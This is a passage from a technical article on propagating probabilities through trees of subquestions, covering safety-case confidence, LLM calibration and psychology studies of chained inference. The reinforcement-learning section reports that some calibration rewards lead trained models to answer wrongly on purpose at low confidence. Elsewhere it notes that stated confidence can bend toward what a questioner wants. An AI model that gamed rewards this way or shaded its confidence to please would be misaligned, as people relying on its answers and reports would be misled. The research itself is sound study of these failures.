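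When all the children must hold, leaving out a necessary condition makes the root's probability too high, and adding an unnecessary one makes it too low. When one child is enough, these errors are reversed. Leaving out Dan would make the probability of having a first-aider too low, and including a colleague whose training has lapsed would make it too high.

One response is to treat the completeness of the split as a separate claim. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, attach a "sideclaim" to each step, for example that a list of hazards is complete, and multiply the confidence from the subclaims by the confidence in the sideclaim. This works for omissions, though it treats the parent as false whenever the list is incomplete, which may make the result too low. It can't correct a split whose subclaims require more than the parent does, because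 the result is already too low and multiplying by a number below 1 lowers it further.

### The dispute over safety arguments

Engineers have for decades used trees of claims, called *safety cases*, to argue that a railway, an aircraft or an oil platform is safe enough to operate. A safety case breaks a claim like "the system is safe" into subclaims supported by tests, analyses and operating records. Several research groups have proposed ways to calculate how much confidence the top claim deserves. Graydon and Holloway examined twelve of these techniques in a 2016 NASA report, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, which they followed with a journal article in 2017. They changed some inputs in the proposers' own worked examples to look for implausible results, and found them for nine of the techniques. The other three had no worked example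 suitable for a fair test.

In one counterexample, the top claim was that all 21 identified hazards had been eliminated or sufficiently reduced. When the evidence that one of them had been dealt with changed from good (0.80 in support) to very bad (0.05 in support and 0.90 against), support for the top claim fell only from 0.801 to 0.765. Graydon and Holloway then described 19 of the well-supported hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what was known about it. Support for the top claim dropped to 0.079, although the wording of the list shouldn't make that much difference.

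In a second counterexample, one technique put confidence that a system was safe at 89.5 per cent when confidence that its hazard list was complete was 85 per cent. Cutting confidence in the list's completeness to 0.1 per cent lowered confidence in safety only to 86.4 per cent.

The third example shows most clearly how information can be lost between nodes. A technique from the SERENE project estimates how often a system fails in one node and the severity of its failures in another, then combines the two estimates. Graydon and Holloway invented two systems with the same list of failure frequencies and the same list of severities, but paired differently. The most frequent failure is the mildest in the first system and the most catastrophic in the second. The second system carries at least 100,000 times the risk of the first, but the technique gives the same result for both because their inputs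 are identical. Better estimates of frequency and severity couldn't separate them, because the parent node receives no information about which frequency goes with which severity.

Bloomfield and Rushby defend quantification but have changed their method. They used to multiply the confidence in the subclaims, or add up the doubts for a more cautious figure. They no longer recommend either for general use, because the results become very low near the top of a large argument and hardly reflect its structure. In their new method, the rule depends on why the argument has several subclaims. The table shows the result of each of their seven rules for the same three subclaims, with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8.

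| How the subclaims relate to the parent | Calculation | Parent's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, dependence unknown (worst case) | one minus the sum of the doubts | 0.55 |
| All needed, independent | product | 0.612 |
| All needed, each judged given the earlier ones | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 |
| Each covers an equal share of the risks | average | 0.85 |
| They cover 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the risks | weighted average | 0.865 |
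| Each supports the parent, but the strongest covers everything the others do | maximum | 0.90 |
| Each supports the parent independently | one minus the product of the doubts | 0.997 |

The remaining doubt ranges from 0.45 to 0.003, a factor of 150, and the three confidences don't determine which row applies. In one of their examples, testing gives 95 per cent confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and a separate static analysis gives 90 per cent. If the two methods fail independently, the combined confidence is 99.5 per cent. If the analysis catches nothing that testing missed, the combined confidence is 95 per cent, which leaves ten times as much doubt.

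Bloomfield and Rushby reply to several of the counterexamples. On the single bad hazard, they concede that their own calculations are also fairly insensitive to one weak subclaim among many. But they say assessors first check whether every subclaim is acceptable as true, and calculate confidence only for arguments that pass. This check would reject a claim with strong evidence against it. That is a reasonable defence of a safety review, but it relies on the check, not the arithmetic. The same defence doesn't work for a tree built to answer an uncertain question, because many of its leaves will be doubtful and the calculation has to deal with them.

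They discuss the wording of the hazard list using a simpler case. Subclaims at 95 and 50 per cent average 72.5 per cent, but splitting the first into ten subclaims at 95 per cent raises the average to 90.9. They call the example contrived and say that each smaller piece would warrant less confidence. Weights, which their own method includes, are a better answer to the problem. If the ten pieces together carry half the risk, as the original subclaim did, the result is still 72.5 per cent. However, somebody has to set those weights, and Graydon and Holloway complain that the papers they reviewed give no guidance beyond examples with equal weights.

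Their reply on completeness is stronger. The argument's 90 per cent confidence is multiplied by the confidence in the sideclaim that the hazard list is complete. The result is 76.5 per cent if confidence in the sideclaim is 85 per cent, and 0.09 per cent if it is 0.1 per cent.

The two sides also disagree about the burden of proof. Graydon and Holloway accept that a technique could fail on extreme cases and still be accurate on ordinary ones, but they want experiments or historical records to show it. Only two of the twelve techniques had been assessed empirically: an experiment with 31 master's students and a survey of 21 safety experts. Bloomfield and Rushby answer with arguments and worked examples, which can show that a rule fits its assumptions but not that assessors will choose the right rule.

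### Remedies and their cost

The most direct remedy is a *joint distribution* over the children, which gives a probability for every combination of their answers. A debate protocol described later asks a model for one. For the two subclaims resting on one document, it would be 0.8 for both true, 0.2 for both false and 0 for the other two combinations. The parent's probability can then be calculated from the distribution, whatever rule the parent uses. But the number of combinations doubles with each extra child, and someone has to estimate a probability for each one. The distribution also covers only the children of one node. If the teacher looked up both the minibus and Carla in the same out-of-date calendar, the dependence is between answers in two different branches, and neither parent's distribution includes it.

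Giving the common source its own node can fix this. The builder asks once whether the calendar is up to date, works through the tree once assuming it is and once assuming it isn't, and averages the two results, weighted by the probability of each assumption. Each additional yes-or-no source doubles the number of passes. Sampling avoids this by drawing one answer for each source per run.

Bloomfield and Rushby give an example from software testing, where engineers derive both the program and the test oracle, which decides whether a test has passed, from one specification. In their invented figures, the specification is right with probability 0.99. If it is right, the program is correct with probability 0.99 and the oracle with probability 0.95. If it is wrong, these probabilities fall to 0.50 and 0.02. The program and the oracle are then both wrong with probability 0.0054 overall, about six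 times what it would be if their errors were independent, and a faulty program is most likely to pass its tests when the oracle is wrong too. Noticing the common source is the hard part. Bloomfield and Rushby say that no automatic procedure can derive such a probability model from the argument, because the argument doesn't record the dependencies.

Another option is to answer the subquestions in order, assuming particular answers to the earlier ones. If all the children must be true, each is judged given that the earlier ones are true. The second subclaim about the document then gets probability 1, and the product is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, the correct value. If one true child is enough, each is judged given that the earlier ones are false. Both rules need only one probability per child, but a more complicated rule may need many more.

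Sometimes the subclaims are already worded so that each one assumes the earlier ones hold. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss an example from Barrett and colleagues, in which a dangerous AI function must be out of service within a week. The subclaims are that monitoring detects new cyber attacks within a day, that staff revise the safety case within five days *of detection*, and that they take the system offline within a day *of the safety claim becoming false*. With confidences of 48, 81 and 56 per cent, the product is about 22 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby treat this product as exact because of the conditional wording.

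Conditional questions are harder to answer, and the nodes can no longer work separately, which was much of the reason for splitting the question. King and colleagues considered this method for their agent trees but chose the plain product instead. They note that exact conditional probabilities give the same result in any order, but a model's estimates may not.

The last option is to report an interval. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, note that intervals preserve distinctions that a single number would erase. The Fréchet bounds need no extra questions, but they are only as accurate as the leaf probabilities, and King and colleagues warn against treating them as a guaranteed range when those probabilities are estimates. The bounds can also be too wide to act on. A teacher who will go ahead with the trip at any probability above 0.5 can decide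 from the range 0.6 to 0.9, but one who requires 0.75 cannot. The second teacher should find out whether Carla and Dan tend to be busy on the same days. If the days they are busy turn out to be independent, the range narrows to between 0.78 and 0.88, even if the teacher learns nothing more about the minibus.

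## How well calibrated are the nodes, and what does their error do to the root?

In the school-trip tree, the teacher started with a probability of 0.9 for the minibus. When a language model answers the leaves, the builder has to get the probabilities from the model. Methods for doing this differ in how much computation and how much access to the model they require.

### Getting a confidence out of a language model

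A language model writes text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Before writing each token, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it wrote gives the probability of the whole text.

The product of the token probabilities is a poor measure of whether an answer is correct, because every further token multiplies it by another number below 1. If each token has probability 0.99, a text of 20 tokens has probability 0.82 and a text of 200 tokens has 0.13, even if both make the same claim. Averaging over the tokens reduces the effect of length but doesn't remove it. Different wordings of the same answer also split its probability. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris".

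Short answers avoid most of this. The builder can ask for a single letter, or show the model a question with a proposed answer and read off the probability of the token "True". But if the model reasons before it answers, the probability of the answer is conditional on the reasoning it has written. Suppose a model reasons towards X in 60 per cent of runs and towards Y in the other 40, and then gives the matching answer with probability 0.99. When the reasoning favours X, the token probability of X is 0.99, but averaged over all the reasoning the model might have written, the probability of X is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 ≈ 0.60.

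Li, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain*, trace overconfidence to this dependence on earlier reasoning. The remedy is to marginalise, which means summing over all possible reasoning texts, but there are far too many of them. They instead use the model's attention weights, which show how strongly each token draws on earlier ones, to find up to ten tokens that matter most to the answer. They then replace these tokens with likely alternatives, one at a time, and sum over about seven versions.

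Verbalised confidence is simpler because the builder asks the model for a number. It works with any model and adds about one line of output per node. The numbers tend to be high and round, and Lin and colleagues add that a model's stated confidence can shift depending on what its questioner seems to want to hear.

The builder can also ask the same question several times and use the share of runs that give the most common answer as the node's probability. This requires a way to tell when two answers mean the same thing, which is harder for actions than for sentences because two different database queries, for example, may return the same result. The share measures consistency, so a model that makes the same mistake every time will look certain.

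Some estimators are trained on examples with known outcomes. One is a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether an answer is correct. Developers can also train the model itself to state more accurate probabilities.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | probability of each token | one run | depends on length, wording and earlier reasoning |
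| Verbalised confidence | text only | one run | usually too high |
| Agreement among samples | text only | one run per sample | repeated mistakes look certain |
| Probe | internal activations | about one run | needs labelled examples |
| Training the model | model weights, or a developer who has done it | one run after training | needs labelled examples and a well-chosen reward |

Many commercial models don't expose token probabilities, as Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) note in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, and a probe needs even deeper access. Someone building on a closed model may therefore have only the probabilities the model states and repeated samples, plus any correction fitted to them afterwards.

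### How good the figures are

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that sufficiently large models were roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, given suitable prompts. But according to Lin and colleagues, the same study found that training on human feedback could make models more overconfident.

On harder tasks, much newer models are badly calibrated. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 programming tasks to agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Another agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before any attempt, after reviewing the finished code, or after reviewing it with instructions to look for bugs. In the ordinary review, the average estimates were 73 per cent for GPT, 77 for Gemini and 61 for Claude.

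| Model | Tasks solved | ECE before / review / bug hunt | AUROC before / review / bug hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 0.35 / 0.42 / 0.30 | 0.62 / 0.58 / 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 0.77 / 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.53 / 0.51 / 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 0.38 / 0.37 / 0.24 | 0.64 / 0.55 / 0.64 |

The estimates were too high and barely separated successes from failures. With 100 tasks, the margins of error around most AUROC values include 0.5. The errors were mostly overestimates. On failed tasks, 62 per cent of estimates were 0.7 or higher, while on successful tasks only 11 per cent were below 0.3.

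Seeing the work didn't reliably improve the forecasts. In one case, an agent gave a task a 45 per cent chance of success before any attempt, because the task might require an exact setting name that the agent couldn't look up. The reviewing agent read plausible-looking code and raised the estimate to 82 per cent, but the code failed. Asking several models didn't help much either. Before the attempt, all three models predicted the same outcome for 87 per cent of tasks, but only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were correct. A parent that treated the three forecasts as independent evidence would become more confident without becoming more accurate.

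A more capable model does not necessarily give better probabilities. Lin and colleagues ran two models on the same 300 questions, which each required facts from several articles, and asked at every step for the probability that the final answer would be right. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 72 per cent correctly and Qwen2.5-32B answered 66 per cent, but Gemini's calibration error was 0.25, twice Qwen's 0.125. In a simulated household, Llama-3.1-8B's forecasts had an AUROC of 0.29, which means they tended to be higher when it failed than when it succeeded.

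A model calibrated on one kind of question may not be calibrated on another. In the same household, a smaller Qwen model was underconfident about its individual steps and overconfident about the whole task. Over the last ten of the 50 permitted steps, its confidence in each step was 0.31 too low on average, and its forecast of final success was 0.42 too high.

### Training models to state better figures

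In ordinary reinforcement learning on questions with known answers, a model earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Guessing costs nothing, and neither does overconfidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a Brier score to the reward. A right answer with stated confidence c earns 1 − (1 − c)², and a wrong one earns −c². If the answer has a true chance p of being right, the expected reward is

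p × [1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − p) × c² = 2pc − c²

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence c equals its true chance p of being right. The reward is then p², so the model also gains by raising p. The paper reports that calibration improved greatly while accuracy held steady, both on the kinds of questions used in training and on others, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse.

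Not every such reward works, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that the proof covers only a particular class of scores. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that some rewards favour deliberately wrong answers. If the reward is the Brier part alone, a model that is right 60 per cent of the time and honestly states 0.6 gets −0.24 on average, but it can get almost 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence near 0. Adding 1 for a right answer fixes this for the Brier score but not for the logarithmic score, where a right answer with confidence c gets 1 + ln c and a wrong one gets ln(1 − c). An honest model with a 30 per cent chance of being right then averages −0.31, so it again does better by answering wrongly on purpose.

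Tan and colleagues found this behaviour in models they trained on practical datasets. A leaf trained with such a reward could be perfectly calibrated and still give the tree no useful information. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses a Brier-based reward, but has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

### Ten slightly wrong leaves

Suppose a root is true exactly when ten independent leaves are all true. Each leaf has a 0.85 probability of being true, but the model gives each 0.95. Multiplying the model's probabilities gives 0.60 for the root, whose true probability is 0.20. Underconfidence makes the root's probability too low. If each leaf is true with probability 0.97 but the model gives 0.90, the root comes out at 0.35 instead of 0.74. If the root is whether a plan will work, someone who acts on any probability above 0.5 would go ahead in the first case, where the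 plan fails about four times in five, and drop the plan in the second, where it works about three times in four.

To see why the errors grow, write the stated probability of leaf i as p_i × (1 + e_i), where p_i is its true probability and e_i is the relative error. The stated root is then the true root multiplied by all the factors (1 + e_i). Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum:

ln(stated root / true root) = Σ ln(1 + e_i) ≈ Σ e_i

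The approximation holds for small errors, so ten leaves that are each 1 per cent too high make the root about 10 per cent too high. In the example, each leaf is too high by a factor of 0.95 / 0.85, or about 1.12, and ten such factors multiplied together make the root too high by a factor of 3.04.

The direction of the errors also matters. If ten leaves are each off by 5 per cent in random directions, the errors partly cancel and the root is typically off by about 16 per cent. If all ten are 5 per cent too high, the root is off by 63 per cent. The errors that Kaddour and colleagues found mostly share a direction, so they would add up.

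The error at the root eventually shrinks as the tree gains leaves, if it is measured as a difference instead of a ratio. When each leaf has a stated probability of 0.95 and a true probability of 0.85, the gap at the root is 0.33 for five leaves, 0.40 for ten and 0.21 for thirty, because both products approach zero. ECE measures differences, so it can make a large tree look better calibrated than a medium one. But with thirty leaves, the stated probability at the root is 28 times the true one, which matters when comparing two unlikely outcomes.

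If a parent node averages its children, ten leaves that are each 0.10 too high make the parent 0.10 too high. If the parent needs only one child to succeed, the errors multiply in the chances of failure. Three independent backup plans that each work with probability 0.85 all fail about 1 time in 300, but if the model gives each plan 0.95, the tree computes about 1 in 8,000, which is 27 times too low.

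Lin and colleagues tested the effect of multiplying probabilities on chains of four unrelated questions, either maths problems or general-knowledge questions. A chain succeeded only if all four answers were right. The calibration error was between 0.16 and 0.20 for single answers, but between 0.36 and 0.53 for the products. In the one condition where errors were measurably correlated, overconfidence in the single answers contributed 0.468 to the error in the product, and dependence contributed 0.048. The questions were unrelated by design, which limited the effect of dependence, so the results could be quite different for a tree whose leaves share sources. But the experiment shows that poorly calibrated leaf probabilities can produce a large error at the root even when the product rule's independence assumption is nearly true.

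Calibrated leaves can still give the root a wrong probability if they don't distinguish easy cases from hard ones. Suppose a model gives every leaf a probability of 0.7. In half of the trees the questions are easy and each leaf is right with probability 0.9, while in the other half they are hard and the probability is 0.5. The leaves are calibrated overall, and multiplying ten of them gives a probability of 0.03 that all ten are right. But all ten are right in 17 per cent of the trees, nearly all of them easy trees. The leaves are dependent even without a common source, because one right answer is a sign that the other questions in the tree are easy.

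### Confidence that rests on a false premise

In the station example, the second step can correctly give bus X a probability of 0.99, because X does go to station A. But this is the probability of the answer *given* the premise, and the premise has a probability of only 0.40.

Resampling only the second step doesn't expose the problem. Five runs that all start from station A will all return bus X, which looks like full agreement. The builder has to resample the station as well to reveal the uncertainty. The same thing happens between AI agents. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent may treat another agent's uncertain claim as fact, which sets off a cascade of errors.

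The parent can correct for the premise by multiplying the two probabilities, but this works only if the second probability assumes the premise is true. If the second step is also given the premise's probability of 0.40, it may lower its own figure for bus X to 0.40. Multiplying the two then gives 0.16, which counts the same doubt twice. The builder can prevent this by stating the assumption in the question, as Rubin-Toles and colleagues do when they have people check mathematical arguments. Their annotators judge whether each claim would be true if all the claims it rests on were true, and an argument passes only if every claim in it does.

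### Keeping the most confident answer

A node often produces several candidate answers and keeps the one with the highest confidence. This biases the confidence upwards, even if the confidences are right on average across all candidates. Suppose each candidate is right with probability 0.7, and the model gives it a confidence of 0.6 or 0.8 at random. With one candidate, the average confidence is 0.7. With four, at least one gets 0.8 in fifteen cases out of sixteen, so the winner's average confidence is 0.79, but it is still right only 70 per cent of the time. If ten necessary leaves are all chosen this way, the average probability stated at the root is 0.092 instead of 0.028.

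Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives its size for systems that test several changes and keep the one with the best measured score. If the measurements share no common error, the winner's score is too high by

(1 − h²) × σ × κ

on average. Here σ is the spread of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are candidates, about 1.03 for four. If confidences behave roughly like such scores, with a spread of 0.10 that is half real in this sense, the best of four is overstated by about 0.05. If all the differences are real, there is no bias.

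A threshold can have the same effect with only one candidate. Suppose an answer has a true probability of 0.7, its stated probability varies around that value with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the node returns only answers stated at 0.8 or higher. About one in six such answers passes, and the stated probabilities of those that pass average 0.85.

Comparing the probabilities of rival answers can reveal overconfidence. If one answer has a probability of 0.8 and a different answer to the same question has 0.7, at least one figure is too high, because only one answer can be right and the probabilities can't add up to more than 1. This check is possible only if the node keeps the probabilities of the answers it rejects.

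Keeping the most confident answer may still be a good way to choose an answer. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) points out that the choice depends only on how the scores rank the candidates for one question. In its example, the best of four responses has a quality of 0.90, but a judge that gives all four the same top score is in effect picking at random, so the average quality of its pick is 0.74. Zhang and colleagues report that methods with good overall calibration are often poor at separating right from wrong answers to a single question. A builder may therefore need one score for choosing the answer and another for estimating its probability.

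Kaddour and colleagues' results provide some evidence of this conflict. For GPT, taking the higher of the estimates made before and after the work gave an AUROC of 0.68, the best of any method they tried on that model, but the average overestimate rose to 0.44. Taking the lower estimate reduced the average overestimate to 0.29, but the AUROC fell to 0.57.

One way to remove the bias is to choose the answer using one set of estimates and take its confidence from a second, independent set. In the example with four candidates, the winner's second estimate would average 0.7 again. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) instead offers a statistical correction that allows any dependence among the candidates' errors.

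### Correcting every node or only the root

A builder with labelled examples can correct the nodes' probabilities instead of replacing them. The simplest common method is *temperature scaling*, which divides the model's raw scores for the possible answers by a fixed number T, the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. For a yes-or-no claim with probability p, this amounts to dividing the log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), by T. The builder picks the T that makes the labels most probable.

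With T = 1.7, a stated 0.95 becomes 0.85, 0.99 becomes 0.94 and 0.70 becomes 0.62. Applying this to each of the ten overconfident leaves brings the root down from 0.60 to its true value of 0.20. But temperature scaling can't move a yes-or-no probability past 0.5, so it can't fix an agent that gives 73 per cent and succeeds 35 per cent of the time. *Platt scaling* can, because it adds a constant to the log odds as well as rescaling them. Kaddour and colleagues report that Platt scaling cut the calibration error of GPT's ordinary reviews from 0.42 to 0.01.

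Correction can lower the calibration error without making the probabilities more informative. These corrections keep the probabilities in the same order, or at most create ties, so they can't add any ability to tell true answers from false ones. In Lin and colleagues' household experiment, a more flexible correction reduced Llama's calibration error from 0.65 to below 0.001 by giving nearly every case the same probability.

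Correcting the nodes requires labels for the subquestions, usually for each kind separately. These labels are often hard to get. For example, a dataset may record whether the trip went ahead but not whether Dan was free. The labeled examples should also resemble the node's inputs in the tree, including premises that turn out to be false. Once the leaves are corrected, the builder can reuse them in new trees and use their probabilities to choose between answers and look for the weakest step.

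Correcting only the root requires one label per tree. On average, it corrects for every kind of error, including errors from dependence and bad splits. But it can't change which answer the tree chose, and it can go wrong when the trees differ in shape. A stated root probability of 0.60 could come from ten leaves at 0.95 or from two at 0.77. If T = 1.7 corrects each leaf's overconfidence, the true probability is 0.20 for the ten-leaf tree and 0.45 for the two-leaf tree. A correction based only on the root's 0.60 would give both trees the same value.

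Lin and colleagues found a similar problem in Qwen's forecasts on the 300 questions. Applying one correction to all steps reduced the overall calibration error from 0.125 to 0.03, but left the overconfidence at late steps almost unchanged. The correction should therefore also account for the number of leaves or the position of the step. A compromise is to use only root labels to train a rule that combines the separate leaf probabilities. In the four-question chains, such a rule removed most of the error that multiplication had caused.

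When trees have similar shapes and the builder needs only a reliable final probability, it is better to use scarce labels to correct the root. When the probabilities inside the tree determine which answer it gives, the builder has to correct the nodes first.

### Filtering a whole graph of claims

*Conformal* methods remove doubtful claims, rather than correcting each probability, until the remaining claims are all correct at a rate the user has chosen. An earlier method by Mohri and Hashimoto filters claims one at a time, which can remove a step that a later step relies on. Rubin-Toles and colleagues, who apply their method to mathematics problems, filter a graph of claims instead, so that the remaining claims still make sense as an argument.

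1. GPT-4 splits an answer into claims, and GPT-4o lists which earlier claims each one rests on.
2. GPT-4 writes five alternative answers. A claim that appears in few of them gets a high risk score. A variant blends this score with the scores of the claims that depend on it.
3. For each possible risk threshold, the method keeps the claims below the threshold and then drops any claim that has lost one it rests on.
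4. On a set of labelled answers, the researchers find the risk level at which each answer's kept claims first include an error.
5. They choose a threshold from these levels. With 99 labelled answers and a permitted error rate of 10 per cent, the cut-off is the tenth-lowest level. The method then applies it to new answers.

The guarantee comes from ranking a new answer's level among those of the 99 labelled answers. If the new answer is drawn in the same way as the others, its level is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. Only the ten lowest places lead to an error, so with a probability of at least 90 per cent, the kept claims are all correct and each follows from those before it. This holds even if GPT-4o draws the graphs badly, provided people label the kept sets of claims directly. Good graphs are needed to show that the method isn't overcautious. With good graphs and an error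 in every original answer, the success rate exceeds the target by at most 1 / (n + 1), where n is the number of labelled answers.

In the experiments, the method reached 90 per cent correctness while keeping close to 80 per cent of the claims, and 85 per cent correctness while keeping nearly 90 per cent of them. GPT's error rate on the original problems fell from 28 per cent to 10 per cent when the researchers gave it the arguments filtered at the 5 per cent setting and asked it to fill in the gaps. With arguments filtered one claim at a time, it fell only to 26 per cent.

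For a tree, the main drawback is that filtering may remove the root. If the final answer rests on every leaf, dropping one leaf drops the answer too. At the 10 per cent setting, only 64 per cent of the error-free filtered outputs contained a correct final answer. The guarantee is also an average over questions like the labelled ones, so it doesn't give the probability that a particular root is true. GPT-4o also struggled to graph long arguments, and its graphs of biographies, whose facts don't build on one another, made no sense.

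## Do people carry doubt through several stages of inference?

The first experiments on subanswer trees put people at the nodes because Ought wanted data to train machine-learning systems to deliberate. The only concrete way it knew to get that data was to record people working on many small tasks in narrow contexts. Language models can now answer the subquestions, but a person may still read the probabilities that reach the top of a tree and act on them. People at the nodes and people reading the final result both have to draw further conclusions from answers that may be wrong.

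### Reports from an unreliable source

Psychologists were studying this problem in the early 1970s. In an overview of a December 1973 journal issue, Schum (1973) described growing awareness that many inferences involve long chains of events between what people observe and the hypotheses they care about. The same issue included the paper by Gettys and colleagues on the "best guess hypothesis".

*The Effect of Data Source Reliability on Intuitive Inference* (Edgar Johnson, 1974) describes the best-guess strategy, citing a 1972 paper by Steiger and Gettys. A person focuses on the most likely first-stage answer, judges what it would imply if it were certain, and then "shades" the estimate to allow for doubt. The same strategy without shading is best-guess passing, which Johnson calls the "as if" approach.

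Johnson tested how people do this in a study for a US Army institute that wanted to improve the handling of doubtful intelligence reports. His participants were 22 enlisted men who had just trained as image interpreters. Each problem showed two urns, each with 100 red and blue balls. One urn held 75 to 95 red balls, and the other held the same number of blue balls. The men imagined that a coin toss picked one of the urns, that someone drew one ball or five from it, and that an agent reported the colours. They knew how often the agent told the truth, which ranged from 60 to 100 per cent of the time. They then named the likelier urn and gave the odds in its favour.

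The correct odds allow for both ways a report of red can arise, as in the pipe-scan example. Either the ball was red and the agent told the truth, or the ball was blue and the agent lied. With the 95–5 urns and a 60 per cent agent, the probability of a report of red is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59 for the mostly red urn and 0.41 for the mostly blue one. The odds in favour of the mostly red urn are therefore only 1.4 to 1, whereas someone who took the report as true would put them at 19 to 1.

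Johnson analysed the answers of 21 of the men, and 20 said they instead worked out odds from the balls and then multiplied them by the agent's reliability. The table shows the effect of multiplying when the agent reports a single ball.

| Urns | Agent's reliability | Correct odds | Odds as if the report were true | Those odds times the reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95–5 | 90% | 6.1 | 19 | 17.1 |
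| 95–5 | 60% | 1.4 | 19 | 11.4 |
| 75–25 | 90% | 2.3 | 3 | 2.7 |
| 75–25 | 60% | 1.2 | 3 | 1.8 |

Multiplying the odds by the agent's reliability discounts strong evidence far too little. An agent who tells the truth half the time gives no information about the urn, so the correct odds are 1 to 1, but multiplying 19 by one half gives odds of 9.5 to 1.

The rule that best matched the men's answers multiplied the odds each man had given for a perfectly reliable agent by the stated reliability. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.80 with the actual answers, against 0.31 for the correct odds. Johnson does not count this as a best-guess strategy, and the men did use the reliability figure. But he also says that they ignored the possibility that something other than the reported event had happened, which best-guess passing also ignores.

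When the agent was perfectly reliable, the men's odds were generally too low, a common finding that psychologists call conservatism. As reliability fell, their odds rose relative to the correct odds, until at 60 per cent they were generally too high. The two errors partly cancelled, so answers based on a moderately reliable agent's reports could look sound even though the method was wrong. The correct discount for unreliability can be large. After five reports of red from the 95–5 urns, the correct odds are about 2.5 million to 1 if the agent never lies, and about 6 to 1 if the agent reports each colour correctly 60 per cent of the time.

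Choosing the likelier urn was easy, and the men got it wrong only once in 1,320 problems. Their reasoning would have looked almost perfect to someone who saw their answers but not their odds.

Johnson cites two 1971 studies with similar results. Schum, DuCharme and DePitts made the evidence uncertain by showing it very briefly. Their participants' estimates were most excessive when the evidence would have been most telling if true. Snapper and Fryback used a source of known reliability and suggested that people were multiplying by that reliability. All of these studies used simple laboratory tasks, and Johnson wanted someone to check the findings in more realistic ones.

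He also proposed three remedies: teaching people the structure of such problems, making them list the other events that could have occurred, and having a computer do the calculation. He suspected that the first two might only turn multipliers into best-guessers, but he expected some net improvement.

### Degrees of belief, or true and false

In later experiments people were unsure about a category or a cause, rather than about a report as in Johnson's task, and many completely ignored the less likely possibility. *Predictions from Uncertain Beliefs* (Johnson, Merchant and Keil, 2015) starts from a 1994 study by Murphy and Ross, in which people looked at drawings by several children. A child called Bob had drawn three of the five triangles, so nearly everyone guessed that a new triangle was his, with about 60 per cent confidence. When asked to predict its colour, they then used only the colours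 in Bob's drawings, as if they were sure he had drawn it.

Johnson and colleagues tested whether this happens only with categories. In one problem, a lake has lost its sculpin fish and its crayfish. Juga snails cause both losses. Scuta snails cause the loss of the fish and aspera snails the loss of the crayfish, so those two species together could also explain both losses. People tend to prefer the explanation with one cause. Participants then read how often bacteria spread in a lake with juga snails and in a lake with the other two species, described with the words "occasionally" and "usually", and estimated the probability of bacteria in this lake.

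The researchers varied the two frequencies separately. If people weigh both explanations, changing "occasionally" to "usually" for either one should raise their estimate. If they treat the more likely explanation as certain, their estimate should rise only when that explanation's frequency is raised.

About 120 people recruited online took part in each version. In Experiment 1 they chose an explanation. In Experiment 2 they gave each explanation a probability, and answered the question about bacteria on a separate page. Experiment 3A dropped the explaining and simply gave participants the probabilities of two rival causes. Experiment 3B also gave them numbers for the frequencies, 20 per cent for "occasionally" and 80 per cent for "usually". The table gives the average estimates, in per cent, of participants who consistently favoured the first cause or rated it at least as likely. (The results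 were similar with everyone included.)

| Experiment | Probability of the likelier cause | Bacteria occasional with both causes | Usual with the likelier cause only | Usual with the less likely cause only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not asked | 51 | 72 | 49 |
| 2 | 66%, as participants judged it | 60 | 71 | 59 |
| 3A | about 65%, given | 66 | 71 | 61 |
| 3B | about 65%, given | 34 | 65 | 48 |
| Correct answer for 3B | 65% | 20 | 59 | 41 |

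In the first three experiments, estimates were no higher when the less likely cause usually came with bacteria. Participants in Experiment 1 may have been almost certain of the simple cause, in which case they would have been right to ignore the other one. Experiment 2 makes that explanation much less plausible, because participants gave the less likely cause a 34 per cent probability and still ignored it.

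The evidence from Experiment 2 is weaker than the flat averages suggest. Participants drew little distinction between "usually" and "occasionally". Changing the word for the more likely cause moved their estimates by only 10 points, so a correct reasoner's estimates would have moved by about 5 points for a cause half as likely. Johnson and colleagues made a similar comparison using each participant's own ratings and found a shortfall of 5.8 points. The shortfall was statistically significant, but by their Bayesian measure the data were only 1.4 times more likely if it was real than if it was not. The same comparison in Experiment 3A gave much stronger evidence, with a shortfall of 9 points and a ratio of about 790.

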